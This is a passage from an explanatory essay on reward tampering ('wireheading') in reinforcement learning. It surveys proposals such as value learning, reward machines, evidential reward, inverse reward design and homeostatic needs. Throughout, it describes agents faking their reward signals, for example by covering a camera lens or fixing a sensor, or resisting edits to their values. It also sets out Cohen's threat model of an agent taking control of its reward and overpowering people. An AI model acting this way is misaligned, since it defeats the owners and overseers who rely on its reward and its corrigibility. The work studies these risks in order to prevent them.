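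The method also relies on assumptions that may not hold for a real machine. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score the state of the world without giving credit for its own settings. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

None of this solves the problem of the cloth. If the robot's current function takes a camera image as input, it will give a perfect score to an image of the cloth, both now and in every future the robot imagines. In another version of the grid world, the agent can tape small pictures of diamonds to its own lens, and its function scores them as real diamonds even if the agent hasn't altered the function.

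Everitt and colleagues address this kind of tampering with a version of Hibbard's idea, calculating the reward from what the agent believes about the world. This doesn't protect the reward function itself, because the original function can't penalise anything once another has replaced it, so the designer also needs the remedy for tampering with the function.

| How the robot scores a plan | Gains by rewriting the software? | Gains by covering the lens? |
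|---|---|---|
| Future functions, applied to images | Yes | Yes |
| Present function, applied to images | No | Yes |
| Future functions, applied to beliefs | Yes | No |
| Present function, applied to beliefs | No | No |

The bottom row holds only if the function reads the beliefs correctly. Suppose the robot stores "90% likely to be clean" as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a function written for the old encoding would then reward dirt. The designer also has to write a good function, since the robot could satisfy a bad one without tampering.

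### Learning the function from rewards

The hard part is writing a reward function over features of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer may want something as vague as making people happy, and may have to express it in terms of a neural network's internal variables, which nobody can interpret. A person who sends the agent rewards doesn't have to define the goal precisely or express it in those variables.

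Dewey suggested a middle way, an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. It gives each of many candidate functions a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that delivers your sandwich. The right function depends on whether you are at home or at work, so the drone should change its goal when it learns where you are.

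In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about its goal, not as the goal itself. This doesn't prevent wireheading on its own, because the agent can tamper with the reward signal so that it indicates an easier goal.

An agent that learns what is valuable from its reward signal can have an incentive to corrupt that signal. Suppose a chess program can either hold a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1, which is the truth, and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. It can also fix its reward sensor at 1. If it does so and loses on purpose, it will observe a lost game and a reward of 1, which fits only the second hypothesis. It would then be certain that losing is worth +1. Judged by that later belief, the plan is worth 1, more than holding the neutral position.

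The proposed solution limits which actions the agent may consider. Before acting, the agent predicts its reward in two ways, first from its model of the world, including the sensor, and then from its beliefs about which utility function is right. It may consider an action only if the two predictions agree. If the program loses with the sensor fixed at 1, the first prediction is a reward of 1 for certain, but the second gives that reward only a 1/3 chance, so the constraint forbids the plan. Losing without the fixed sensor is still allowed, but its expected value is (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

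Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent bound by this constraint scores each action a by

$$\sum_{u} C(u) \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

where P(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's present belief in the utility function u. The reward has dropped out, so the agent has no incentive to fake it. It can still learn from rewards once they arrive. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your mind about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Nor does the designer have to list which actions count as tampering.

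Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea on a toy problem with five situations and four sensor settings. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent's rule usually allowed only actions with an accurate sensor setting. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point and leave open how to build such beliefs for a realistic agent.

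Everitt and colleagues describe another way to keep the agent from steering what it learns. The agent tries to infer what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking up to the user and waiting. Manipulating the user can't change that reward function, although the agent might still interrogate the user to learn it sooner.

A value learner might also resist learning. If it pursued only its best guess at each step, it would have a reason to stop its later selves from guessing differently. But London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under broad conditions, an agent that is unsure of its own values expects to gain by pausing to refine them. The theorem does not guarantee that the refined values will be the ones its designer had in mind.

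### Reward machines

Most working systems have no model of the world that a designer could score directly. A reward machine is a simpler way to define reward over features. A detector labels events in the raw observations, such as "dirt lifted" or "dirt in bin", and a small finite-state machine gives a reward when the right sequence of labels occurs.

Here is one for Osei's simulated cleaner, which learned to hide dirt under a rug.

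| Machine's state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Dirt lifted | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Dirt in bin | Empty | 1 |
| Carrying | Dirt under rug | Empty | 0 |

The learner sees the machine's state along with its usual observations, so the machine also serves as the kind of memory that the mop-and-vacuum problem required. A learner with access to the rules can also learn more from each experience by working out what reward the same event would have produced in every other state of the machine. In her 2025 talk *Programmatic Reward Models*, Sheila McIlraith, who helped to develop reward machines, discussed how a reward function's structure can help agents learn, plan and remember.

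Reward machines make it easier for designers to specify what they want, but they don't remove the agent's motive to tamper. The labels come from a detector, and an ordinary learner still maximises the number that the machine outputs. If a picture of dirt in a bin triggers the label for dirt in a bin, the machine gives a reward of 1 for the picture.

### The agent only has its sensors

A reader of Heinisch's essay asked how a machine can tell real utility from apparent utility when it has only sensory data. This problem seems to threaten the whole approach of defining reward over features of the world.

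Supporters can reply that the robot chooses its plan before it hangs the cloth, when its model is still based on accurate readings. The model predicts the image and the floor separately, so it predicts that the cloth will change the image but not the floor. A robot that uses the same camera for navigation has a further reason to leave the lens alone, unless the reward function has its own camera.

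The reply works only if the model represents the floor. Everitt and colleagues note that when a model is trained to predict future observations, keeping track of a hidden fact helps only if a later observation could reveal it. A cloth can fall off, so a robot that remembers the dirt underneath will predict better than one that doesn't. If nothing could expose the dirt, the robot could predict every image perfectly without representing the floor.

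Hibbard accepts that his design needs an accurate model, but says that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is true of generally bad models, but a model could be accurate enough for almost everything and still be wrong about the one variable that the utility function depends on. Further learning might also change the agent's concepts, so that "dirt" no longer refers to what the designer meant.

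### Does the agent plan with the function at all?

Everything so far assumes an agent that holds an explicit function and uses it to compare plans. For many learning agents, the reward function is instead part of the training process, which uses it to adjust the agent after it acts. Even a reward carefully defined over clean floors may therefore not produce an agent that aims at clean floors.

Steven Byrnes and Abram Demski argued about this in the comments on an essay by Byrnes. Demski co-wrote *Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats building an AI as delegating to a more capable successor. Such delegation is hard to do well if you can't write out exactly what you want.

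Byrnes's essay *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent with a learned model of the world, a planner, and a value function that scores concepts in the model. A separate calculator sends rewards, which gradually change the value function. The calculator might only check whether someone is pressing a button, but the value function can score anything the agent can think of, including modifying the reward calculator.

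Demski objected that an agent that imagines whole futures could add up the rewards in them, provided it had access to the reward function. Byrnes replied that it doesn't have access, because some rewards depend on things like whether a person will be pleased, which the agent has to learn to predict. Demski considered this dangerous and argued that the agent should be able to consult the function directly, as Dewey's agents do, because "learning the reward function is asking for trouble". An agent that predicts its rewards can come to aim at whatever makes the prediction high. Demski admitted that writing the function by hand is risky too.

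In the same comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes then proposed a different way to see the design. The value function serves as the utility function, because the agent uses it to choose between plans. The reward function is more like an external process that occasionally edits the value function. On this view, the agent doesn't automatically want to wirehead. It will want to only if its value function has come to favour wireheading, much as some people are hedonists and others aren't.

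Demski found this reasonable but called the situation "a big mess", because it's hard to see what evidence would rule out the wrong value function. Byrnes's essay makes the same point. A value function that assigns value to the reward signal itself fits every reward the agent has ever received. If the robot has only ever cleaned under an open lens, "clean floors are good" and "high readings are good" fit its training equally well. If it ever tries the cloth and receives a 1, the update favours "high readings are good".

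Byrnes's reply shows that an agent trained by rewards could end up caring about the floor, but it doesn't show how a designer would ensure this. The guarantees for current-reward-function agents don't apply to this agent either, since they depend on a function that the designer wrote and the agent consults. Byrnes also grants that his agent may have an incentive to subvert the process that edits its values. Demski would hesitate to make rewards the only feedback that people give. Byrnes sympathised, but was "a bit stumped" about how to build the alternative.

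## The case for treating the signal as evidence of value

Byrnes and Demski left open how an agent that learns from rewards could come to aim at a clean floor rather than a high reading. One proposal is to give the agent an aim it can't observe directly and have it treat the reward signal only as evidence of how well that aim is being met. Everitt and Hutter's constrained agent already treated reward this way. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has since turned the idea into a general theory of reward, which he calls evidentialism.

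De Font-Reaulx presented the theory in a talk in May 2026. The talk's slides and the abstract of de Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, only outline the theory. They give the mathematical results without proofs, which are in an appendix to the dissertation, according to the abstract.

### Two jobs for one number

De Font-Reaulx doubts that anything in a person or an animal could both teach the agent and be its goal, as reward does in ordinary reinforcement learning. It would have to be simple enough for innate machinery to produce as a teaching signal, and also be something the agent tries to achieve.

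He considers two existing views, one that explains well how reward guides learning and another that explains well how it serves as a goal. Nativists identify reward with the signals that primary reinforcers such as food, sex and injury set off. These signals are good for guiding learning, but if they are also the goal, then science and love are only ways to get more of them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. People see such behaviour, for example compulsive scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can resist it on reflection. The rival view identifies reward with achieving what a person wants for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. Those are plausible goals, but people acquire them, presumably by learning, and that learning would already need a goal.

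Evidentialism separates the learning signal from the goal. Innate signals drive learning, and the goal is a latent value (de Font-Reaulx calls it "basic value") that the mind estimates and tries to increase. He compares this to seeing. A tree produces a signal at the retina, and the brain uses it to estimate how far away the tree is. The estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Food likewise produces a reward signal, which updates an estimate of how good the food is. The estimate can also change without new reward, as when someone wants a donut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

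De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence of value would not wirehead, because it would only give itself misleading evidence about its goal. By this argument, the agent can disregard a manufactured reward, just as a person who knows that a picture is an optical illusion can disregard what it suggests about distance.

### A hidden parameter

In the formal version, a step consists of taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. A hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u of each step. The agent never sees the true parameter, θ\*, but after each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the step and on θ. The agent tries to maximize the long-run total of u, not of o. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which o always equals u.

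A Bayesian agent gives each possible θ a probability, updates the probabilities after every observation, and averages over them to value a state. A simpler agent can run the usual temporal-difference update with o in place of r. According to the slides, its estimates still converge on the true long-run basic value if it stores a separate estimate for every state and if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s, a, s', \theta^*] = u_{\theta^*}(s, a, s')$$

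The signal has to be right on average for each kind of step. Suppose eating an apple has a basic value of 0.6, and the signal is 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Each update moves the estimate a little towards the latest signal, so the errors cancel out and the estimate settles near 0.6.

The method fails when the signal's errors all point the same way. In de Font-Reaulx's example, the goal is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. If a donut has a basic value of −0.2 and always produces a signal of 0.9, the estimate of its value rises to 0.9, and eating more donuts only confirms it.

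Covering the lens with a cloth breaks the condition in the same way, because the camera software then reports 1 whatever the state of the floor. A temporal-difference learner would therefore value a covered lens exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does, even if we call the signal "evidence". An agent needs a model of how the cloth affects the camera to discount the reading, and a Bayesian agent can have one. The convergence result for simple learners therefore does not support the claim about wireheading, which applies only to more sophisticated agents.

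### A person who knows the goal

AI researchers had already designed agents around a hidden goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot's aim of maximizing the person's reward function is fixed from the start, and it learns what that function is by watching the person. If it sees someone go to the coffee machine every morning, it learns to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

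The person also gains when the robot learns, which makes teaching worthwhile. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to act as if alone would conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less, the robot concludes that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, doing what an expert would do alone is not the best way to teach the robot.

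This robot learns from its supervisor's actions instead of a number, so it has no reading to inflate. It can still misinterpret those actions. For instance, it might mistake something the supervisor does in one room for a wish to stay there, and come to value that room far too highly.

### The written reward as a clue

A designer who does write a reward function can also treat it as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot ask which true reward functions would have led a competent designer to write the one it was given. They assume that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

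$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

Here w̃ is the written list of weights on features such as grass and dirt, w\* is the true list, and M̃ is the training environment. The term φ̃ is the amount of each feature the robot would meet in training if it followed the written weights. A larger β means the robot assumes a more competent designer.

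In the main example from "Inverse Reward Design", Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, forgetting that the world also contains lava. Because the training maps have no lava, the robot's feature count for lava is zero, and every possible weight on lava explains her choice of reward function equally well. The robot should conclude that it doesn't know what Alice thinks of lava, even though her reward function appears to treat it as neutral.

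Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose it assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves time worth 2. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible weights. In that case the shortcut's total reward is −8, so the robot goes round. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

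In simulation the cautious robot avoided lava, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. A robot that took the written reward literally did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, while the cautious robot did worse because Alice's wishes were harder to infer from squares that had already been sorted. The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. If the robot measures every plan against staying put, for example, it will move only when moving is better under every candidate function. Comparing plans with typical behaviour in training worked best in the experiments, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this was because the test maps resembled the training maps. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will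 also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

The method applies directly to the camera. If the owner tested the cleaning robot only with an open lens, "count the clean tiles" and "count the tiles that look clean" would have produced the same behaviour in every test, so the robot has no reason to prefer the second just because the designer wrote it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a similar case with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took its reward function literally could end up in the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both sensors.

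### When the readings are wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that sees its rewards but can't trust them. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The observed reward in this case is wrong even on average, so the case doesn't meet de Font-Reaulx's condition for convergence.

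"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that, with no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every possible world. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. The shower may truly be worth 0 and the cakes 0.8, or the shower may truly be worth 1 and the cakes only 0.2, because the sensor goes wrong in the kitchen. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. Every possible world has such a mirror image, with each true reward r replaced by 1 − r. Over t steps, whatever the robot does, its true totals in the two worlds add up to t, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The worst-case loss of any agent is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

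An agent that treats reward as evidence thus needs to know something in advance about how that evidence can mislead. Designers might guarantee that the readings are accurate in some states, such as when the robot is in the laboratory, and limit how many others are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that, despite these guarantees, Bayesian agents that try to correct for the corruption can still do almost as badly as possible, even in easy environments where they can't get trapped and good rewards are common. Richer data helps, such as stories from which the agent can learn what people value. So does making the agent choose with some randomness among high-scoring options (quantilisation), provided that good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

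### Learning about one's own values

Wentworth and Lorell, in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that reward gives people evidence about their own values. They start from remarks by people who thought they wanted something until they tried it, which seem to express a mistaken belief about one's own values. If people can be wrong about their values, they need evidence about them.

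Suppose you eat escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. They taste good, so you raise your estimate of their value. Then you learn that they are ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower it. Someone tells you that they're very healthy, and the estimate rises again without any new reward, because you already believe that health is valuable. Finally, you remember that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This explains the disgust whether or not you value escamoles, so you partly reverse the downgrade. Lorell compares this last step to finding a wet pavement and then learning that the sprinklers were on last night, which makes rain a less likely explanation.

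An agent would have to take the last step with the reading from a covered camera. But Lorell also asks what, if anything, the "real values" behind the evidence correspond to. De Font-Reaulx replies that basic value is whatever quantity in the mind regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness. Psychologists could explain Kurt's behaviour completely even if nothing in the world is holy.

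That may be enough to explain what Kurt does, but it makes "misleading evidence" hard to define. If nothing makes Kurt's estimates accurate, a signal can be misleading only in the sense that it conflicts with his other reactions. A robot's designer can avoid this problem by stipulating that θ stands for what the owner wants, though the robot may or may not be able to find out what that is.

### The message and what it refers to

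Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can't be sure what people are rewarding. If people send it a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that". The agent then has a reason to take control of the reward, as Ring and Orseau's agents did with the delusion box.

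In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent. The agent might think that its reward is the number on the box, or the number the camera sees. Both ideas fit everything it has experienced, even though by assumption nobody made a mistake in defining the goal.

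The cleaning robot faces the same choice. On the busy floor from the previous section, people keep making messes, and steady cleaning keeps six of the ten tiles clean. Let p be the probability the robot gives to "the signal is what matters", and 1 − p the probability it gives to "the floor is what matters".

| Plan | If the floor matters | If the signal matters | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
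| Clean at every step | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cover the lens and stop cleaning | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| Cover the lens, then clean | 5.4 | 10 | 5.4 + 4.6p |

If the robot considers only the first two plans, it covers the lens when p is above 0.6. The third plan is a hedge that cleans the floor nearly as well and gets the full signal. If the robot can clean as well with the lens covered, the hedge beats honest cleaning once p is above about 0.13.

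While the lens is open, both hypotheses predict the same readings, so by Bayes' rule those readings never change p. A robot that has cleaned for ten years without covering the lens is therefore as likely to cover it as it was on its first day.

The robot could also experiment with the cloth. In Cohen's account, such a test pushes the agent towards tampering. If the agent holds up a paper with a different number between the box and the camera, it receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box. De Font-Reaulx's agent can hold a further hypothesis that survives this test. Suppose the robot covers the lens while six tiles are clean.

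| Hypothesis | Predicted reading under the cloth | Fits the actual reading of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is the share of clean tiles | 0.6 | No |
| Reward is the camera reading, and the reading is what matters | 1 | Yes |
| Reward is the camera reading, but the floor is what matters | 1 | Yes |

Evidentialism protects the agent from one bad inference. An ordinary learner that tries the cloth finds that covering increases its reward, whereas an evidentialist agent with a good model learns nothing about its goal, so p doesn't change. But the agent's safety then depends entirely on the initial value of p.

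A complaint from the owner doesn't settle the matter, because the robot can interpret it in the same two ways. When his interviewers suggested marking some rewards as false, Cohen pointed out that the agent could conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the "false" button. The added exception makes this hypothesis somewhat more complicated, so an agent that favours simple explanations would give it less weight. He thought it worth investigating whether designers could add enough such complications to make an agent ignore the hypothesis.

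Designers could also set p to zero by leaving "the signal matters" off the agent's list of possible goals. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the designer chooses which values of θ are possible and could allow only those that concern tiles. But the designer would then have to describe the goal in terms of world features, which is work that learning from evidence was supposed to reduce. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen adds that nobody can give an agent a complete model of the real world, so the agent has to consider many hypotheses of its own. These include some in which its goal is to control the device that delivers its information, whether that information is a reward or a view of someone's actions.

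### Six assumptions and some ways out

Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced agent with long-term plans would take over the world and use all available resources to protect its signal, and that people would not survive this. His argument rests on six assumptions. The table paraphrases them and lists ways each could fail, mostly from Cohen's essay.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
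| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It has mastered one narrow task without needing to ask where rewards come from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more rationally | It is pessimistic about untried actions, or stays close to imitating people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that the signal matters | It has only ever seen chessboards, so a world that contains its own computer is a far more complicated idea |
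| It can test the idea cheaply | It cares only about the next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
| Some course of action would give it control of the signal | Its designers seal it in a room with its operator for each session |
| It can beat the people who try to stop it | It isn't capable enough |

Cohen gives at most a 10% chance that every dangerous agent built by people who ignore his argument would happen to break at least one of its assumptions. His estimates are guesses, and a designer could deliberately cause several of the failures in the table. Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to do this, each with reservations: short horizons, imitation, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning.

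A short horizon helps against schemes that take a long time to raise the reading. But a short-sighted robot that believes the signal matters will still hang the cloth over the lens, because this takes one step and immediately brings a reading of 1.

Risk aversion works better in this example. A robot that judges each plan by its worst case gives cleaning a score of 6, covering and stopping a score of 0, and covering and then cleaning a score of 5.4. It therefore keeps cleaning at any value of p, as long as it finds "the floor matters" plausible enough to consider. Ordinary experience can't rule out that hypothesis either, which protects a pessimistic agent, although the same tie endangers an agent that averages over hypotheses. De Font-Reaulx's claim that a rational evidentialist agent doesn't wirehead therefore needs the added assumption that the agent is risk-averse or that p starts very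 low. The pessimistic robot would still walk past the pot of gold. Pessimistic learning is also hard to put into practice. Cohen, who had worked out the theory of a pessimistic agent, told interviewers that he was stuck on getting it to work.

### Can an agent learn its objective?

Sripada's argument in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* seems to rule out learning a goal from evidence. Sripada points out that a learning algorithm adjusts its parameters to do well by some objective. The objective makes learning possible, so the algorithm can't learn it too. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the objective. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes might choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it can't learn to choose them knowingly and competently.

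Sripada anticipates several replies. A designer could add a second process that learns the reward function, but that process would need a fixed objective of its own. The designer could instead give the agent an open-ended target, such as "do whatever morality requires", and let it work out the details. But another agent might start with "do whatever your selfish interests require", and no moral reasoning would persuade it.

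The closest reply to evidentialism is an analogy with Bayesian belief. People who start with different opinions tend to converge as evidence accumulates, provided nobody starts out certain, so perhaps agents that start with different reward functions would converge too. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond to an agent's value estimates, which do change with learning, not to its reward function. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, and evidence doesn't change that rule.

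An evidentialist can accept nearly all of this. De Font-Reaulx also holds that the target never changes and that only the agent's beliefs about it do. Evidentialism treats "clean floors are good" as one of those beliefs, and Sripada agrees that beliefs can be learned. Sripada allows for something similar in people. A child might come to love the Detroit Lions because games mean time with Dad and friends, and afterwards the team itself produces reward signals. Sripada suggests that learning about a latent variable could roughly explain the attachment, although its innate basis stays fixed.

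But "pursue basic value, whatever it is" is an open-ended target. In de Font-Reaulx's decision process, much of its content comes from the assumed link between θ and the observations, which determines what each signal is evidence for. Imagine two robots that receive identical readings. One assumes that the reading tracks value only while the lens is open, and the other assumes that a high reading always means high value. When each covers its lens with the cloth and gets a 1, the first ignores the reading and the second concludes that covered lenses are good. More readings won't make them agree, because each interprets new readings using its own assumption. A robot could weigh the two assumptions against each other, but it would then need a fixed view of what counts as evidence for each. The designer therefore still has to specify something in advance, including how the camera can fail.

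## The case for reward defined over the agent's internal state

A designer who can't foresee every way a camera might fail could instead compute the reward from the agent's internal state. One proposal rewards the agent for relieving needs such as hunger. Another bases the reward on the agent's thoughts, including its plans and beliefs. Supporters of both point out that animals and people learn without anyone giving them a score.

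### Reward as relief

Psychologists proposed in the 1940s that animals act to bring their needs back into balance. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. Each bodily variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a current level h and a preferred level h\*, called its setpoint. The drive is the distance between the current levels and the setpoints:

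$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

H_t is the list of all N levels at time t, and the fixed numbers m and n control how steeply the drive rises as the gaps widen. An outcome such as a meal changes the levels by K_t, and its reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

If an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, its drive with m = n = 2 is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5.

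| Outcome | Food gap afterwards | Water gap afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units of food | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 units of water | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| 1.5 units of each | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.92 | 2.08 |
| 10 units of water | 3 | 6 too many | 6.71 | −1.71 |

The animal is thirstier than it is hungry, so water is worth more than the same amount of food, and a mixture is worth more than either. Too much water has negative value. Hunger also lowers the value of water. If the animal had not been hungry, the same 3 units of water would have been worth 3 instead of 1.84.

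Keramati and Gutkin show that when n > m > 1, the formula reproduces four patterns from animal experiments. Larger portions are more rewarding, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, animals prefer a safe option to a risky one with the same average, and one unmet need makes it less rewarding to relieve another. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

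It may seem odd to reward an animal for a change in its condition and not for the condition itself. Adding up the rewards shows why this works:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The animal can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can increase its return only by keeping its future drives low. The policy that collects the most reward is therefore also the one that keeps the body closest to its setpoints. This holds only if γ is below 1. Without discounting, the return over any period is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that starved for a month and ate on the last day would do as well as one that ate every day. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

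The model also covers preparation for a need that hasn't arisen yet. If a cue always comes before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, animals learn to warm themselves when the cue appears. On the first day the cue appears without the injection, they overheat. A simulated agent that learned from drive reduction acquired the same response, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the setpoint.

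It is less clear whether brains compute anything like D. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies the model to salt appetite, acknowledges that the model's link to neural circuits still needs study. Experiments have found hints that the brain encodes internal states, but the signals could reflect either the levels or the drive.

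### The reward paradox

Reinforcement learning assumes that the environment sends the agent a reward through a dedicated channel, as a video game does when it awards points for each action. An animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox".

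Evolution may have built in a converter from sensations to rewards, and Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs like hunger. But a hamburger is less rewarding to someone nervous about an exam, and even less so to a committed vegetarian, and it would be strange to count moods and moral convictions as part of the external environment. If reward is instead a reduction in the distance between the present state and a desired one, the agent can produce it without an external score.

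The model also extends from bodily needs to learned goals. On this account, people acquire setpoints for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. A student who decides to become a lawyer picks that goal without comparing the lifetime reward of every possible career. She sees that law school would bring her closer to it, and studies for her exams. Each step is rewarding because it reduces her distance from the goal.

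In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. When choosing between offers, they gave about equal weight to how many animals each offer contained and to how unbalanced their zoo had become. This fits a model with two separate needs. But it is weak evidence that people generally think this way, because the payment rule made balance profitable, and Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that both animals were ultimately exchanged for money.

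Learned setpoints raise a harder problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people choose goals because they expect reward from reaching them. If reward is the distance travelled towards a goal, that explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield recognise this and suggest that people may derive complex goals from simple ones, or adopt them from friends and advertising, but they admit they don't know. They also accept that some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full, comes from liking alone.

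Designers face two further difficulties. First, an agent that can choose its own setpoints can close any gap by moving the setpoint to its current state. Second, whether the student has become a lawyer is a fact about the world, so the "internal state" here is her estimate of her progress. Bad evidence can therefore distort the reward, since a forged exam result that fooled her would narrow the gap as much as a real one.

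### Why a limited need might be safer

Bodily needs, unlike most artificial rewards, can be satisfied. A machine rewarded for every paperclip always gains from making another, but one with a setpoint of 100 paperclips loses a little by making the 101st.

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argue that AI safety research has neglected this feature of biology, and they offer grid-world tests to measure it. The tests cover needs with a setpoint, multiple objectives that an agent must balance, objectives with diminishing returns, and resources shared between agents. They hope that an agent with limited objectives has less reason to take extreme actions for any one of them.

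An agent can still mishandle a limited goal. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models similar tasks in text form, over long runs. The models mostly kept a single need near its target. When they had to balance several, they sometimes did well for a while and then began increasing one quantity without limit, even though their context windows were far from full. The models only read about these needs in their instructions, so the test doesn't show what would happen if such needs had shaped their training.

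Capping the reward also doesn't cap the agent's effort. An agent that wants a full battery for the next thousand years can still gain very slightly by securing its power supply against anyone who might cut it off. Cohen makes a similar argument about agents that protect their reward signal. A setpoint answers this argument only if the agent considers the remaining risk too small to be worth reducing.

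### An action that resets the needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a cap at least removes the attraction of tampering. The agents learned two small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either puzzle earned a reward of up to 1, and faster solutions earned more.

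The agents also had three needs: to explore, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. It grew a little at every step and fell when the agent did the matching activity. The agent's drive was the sum of its squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step included the fall in the drive.

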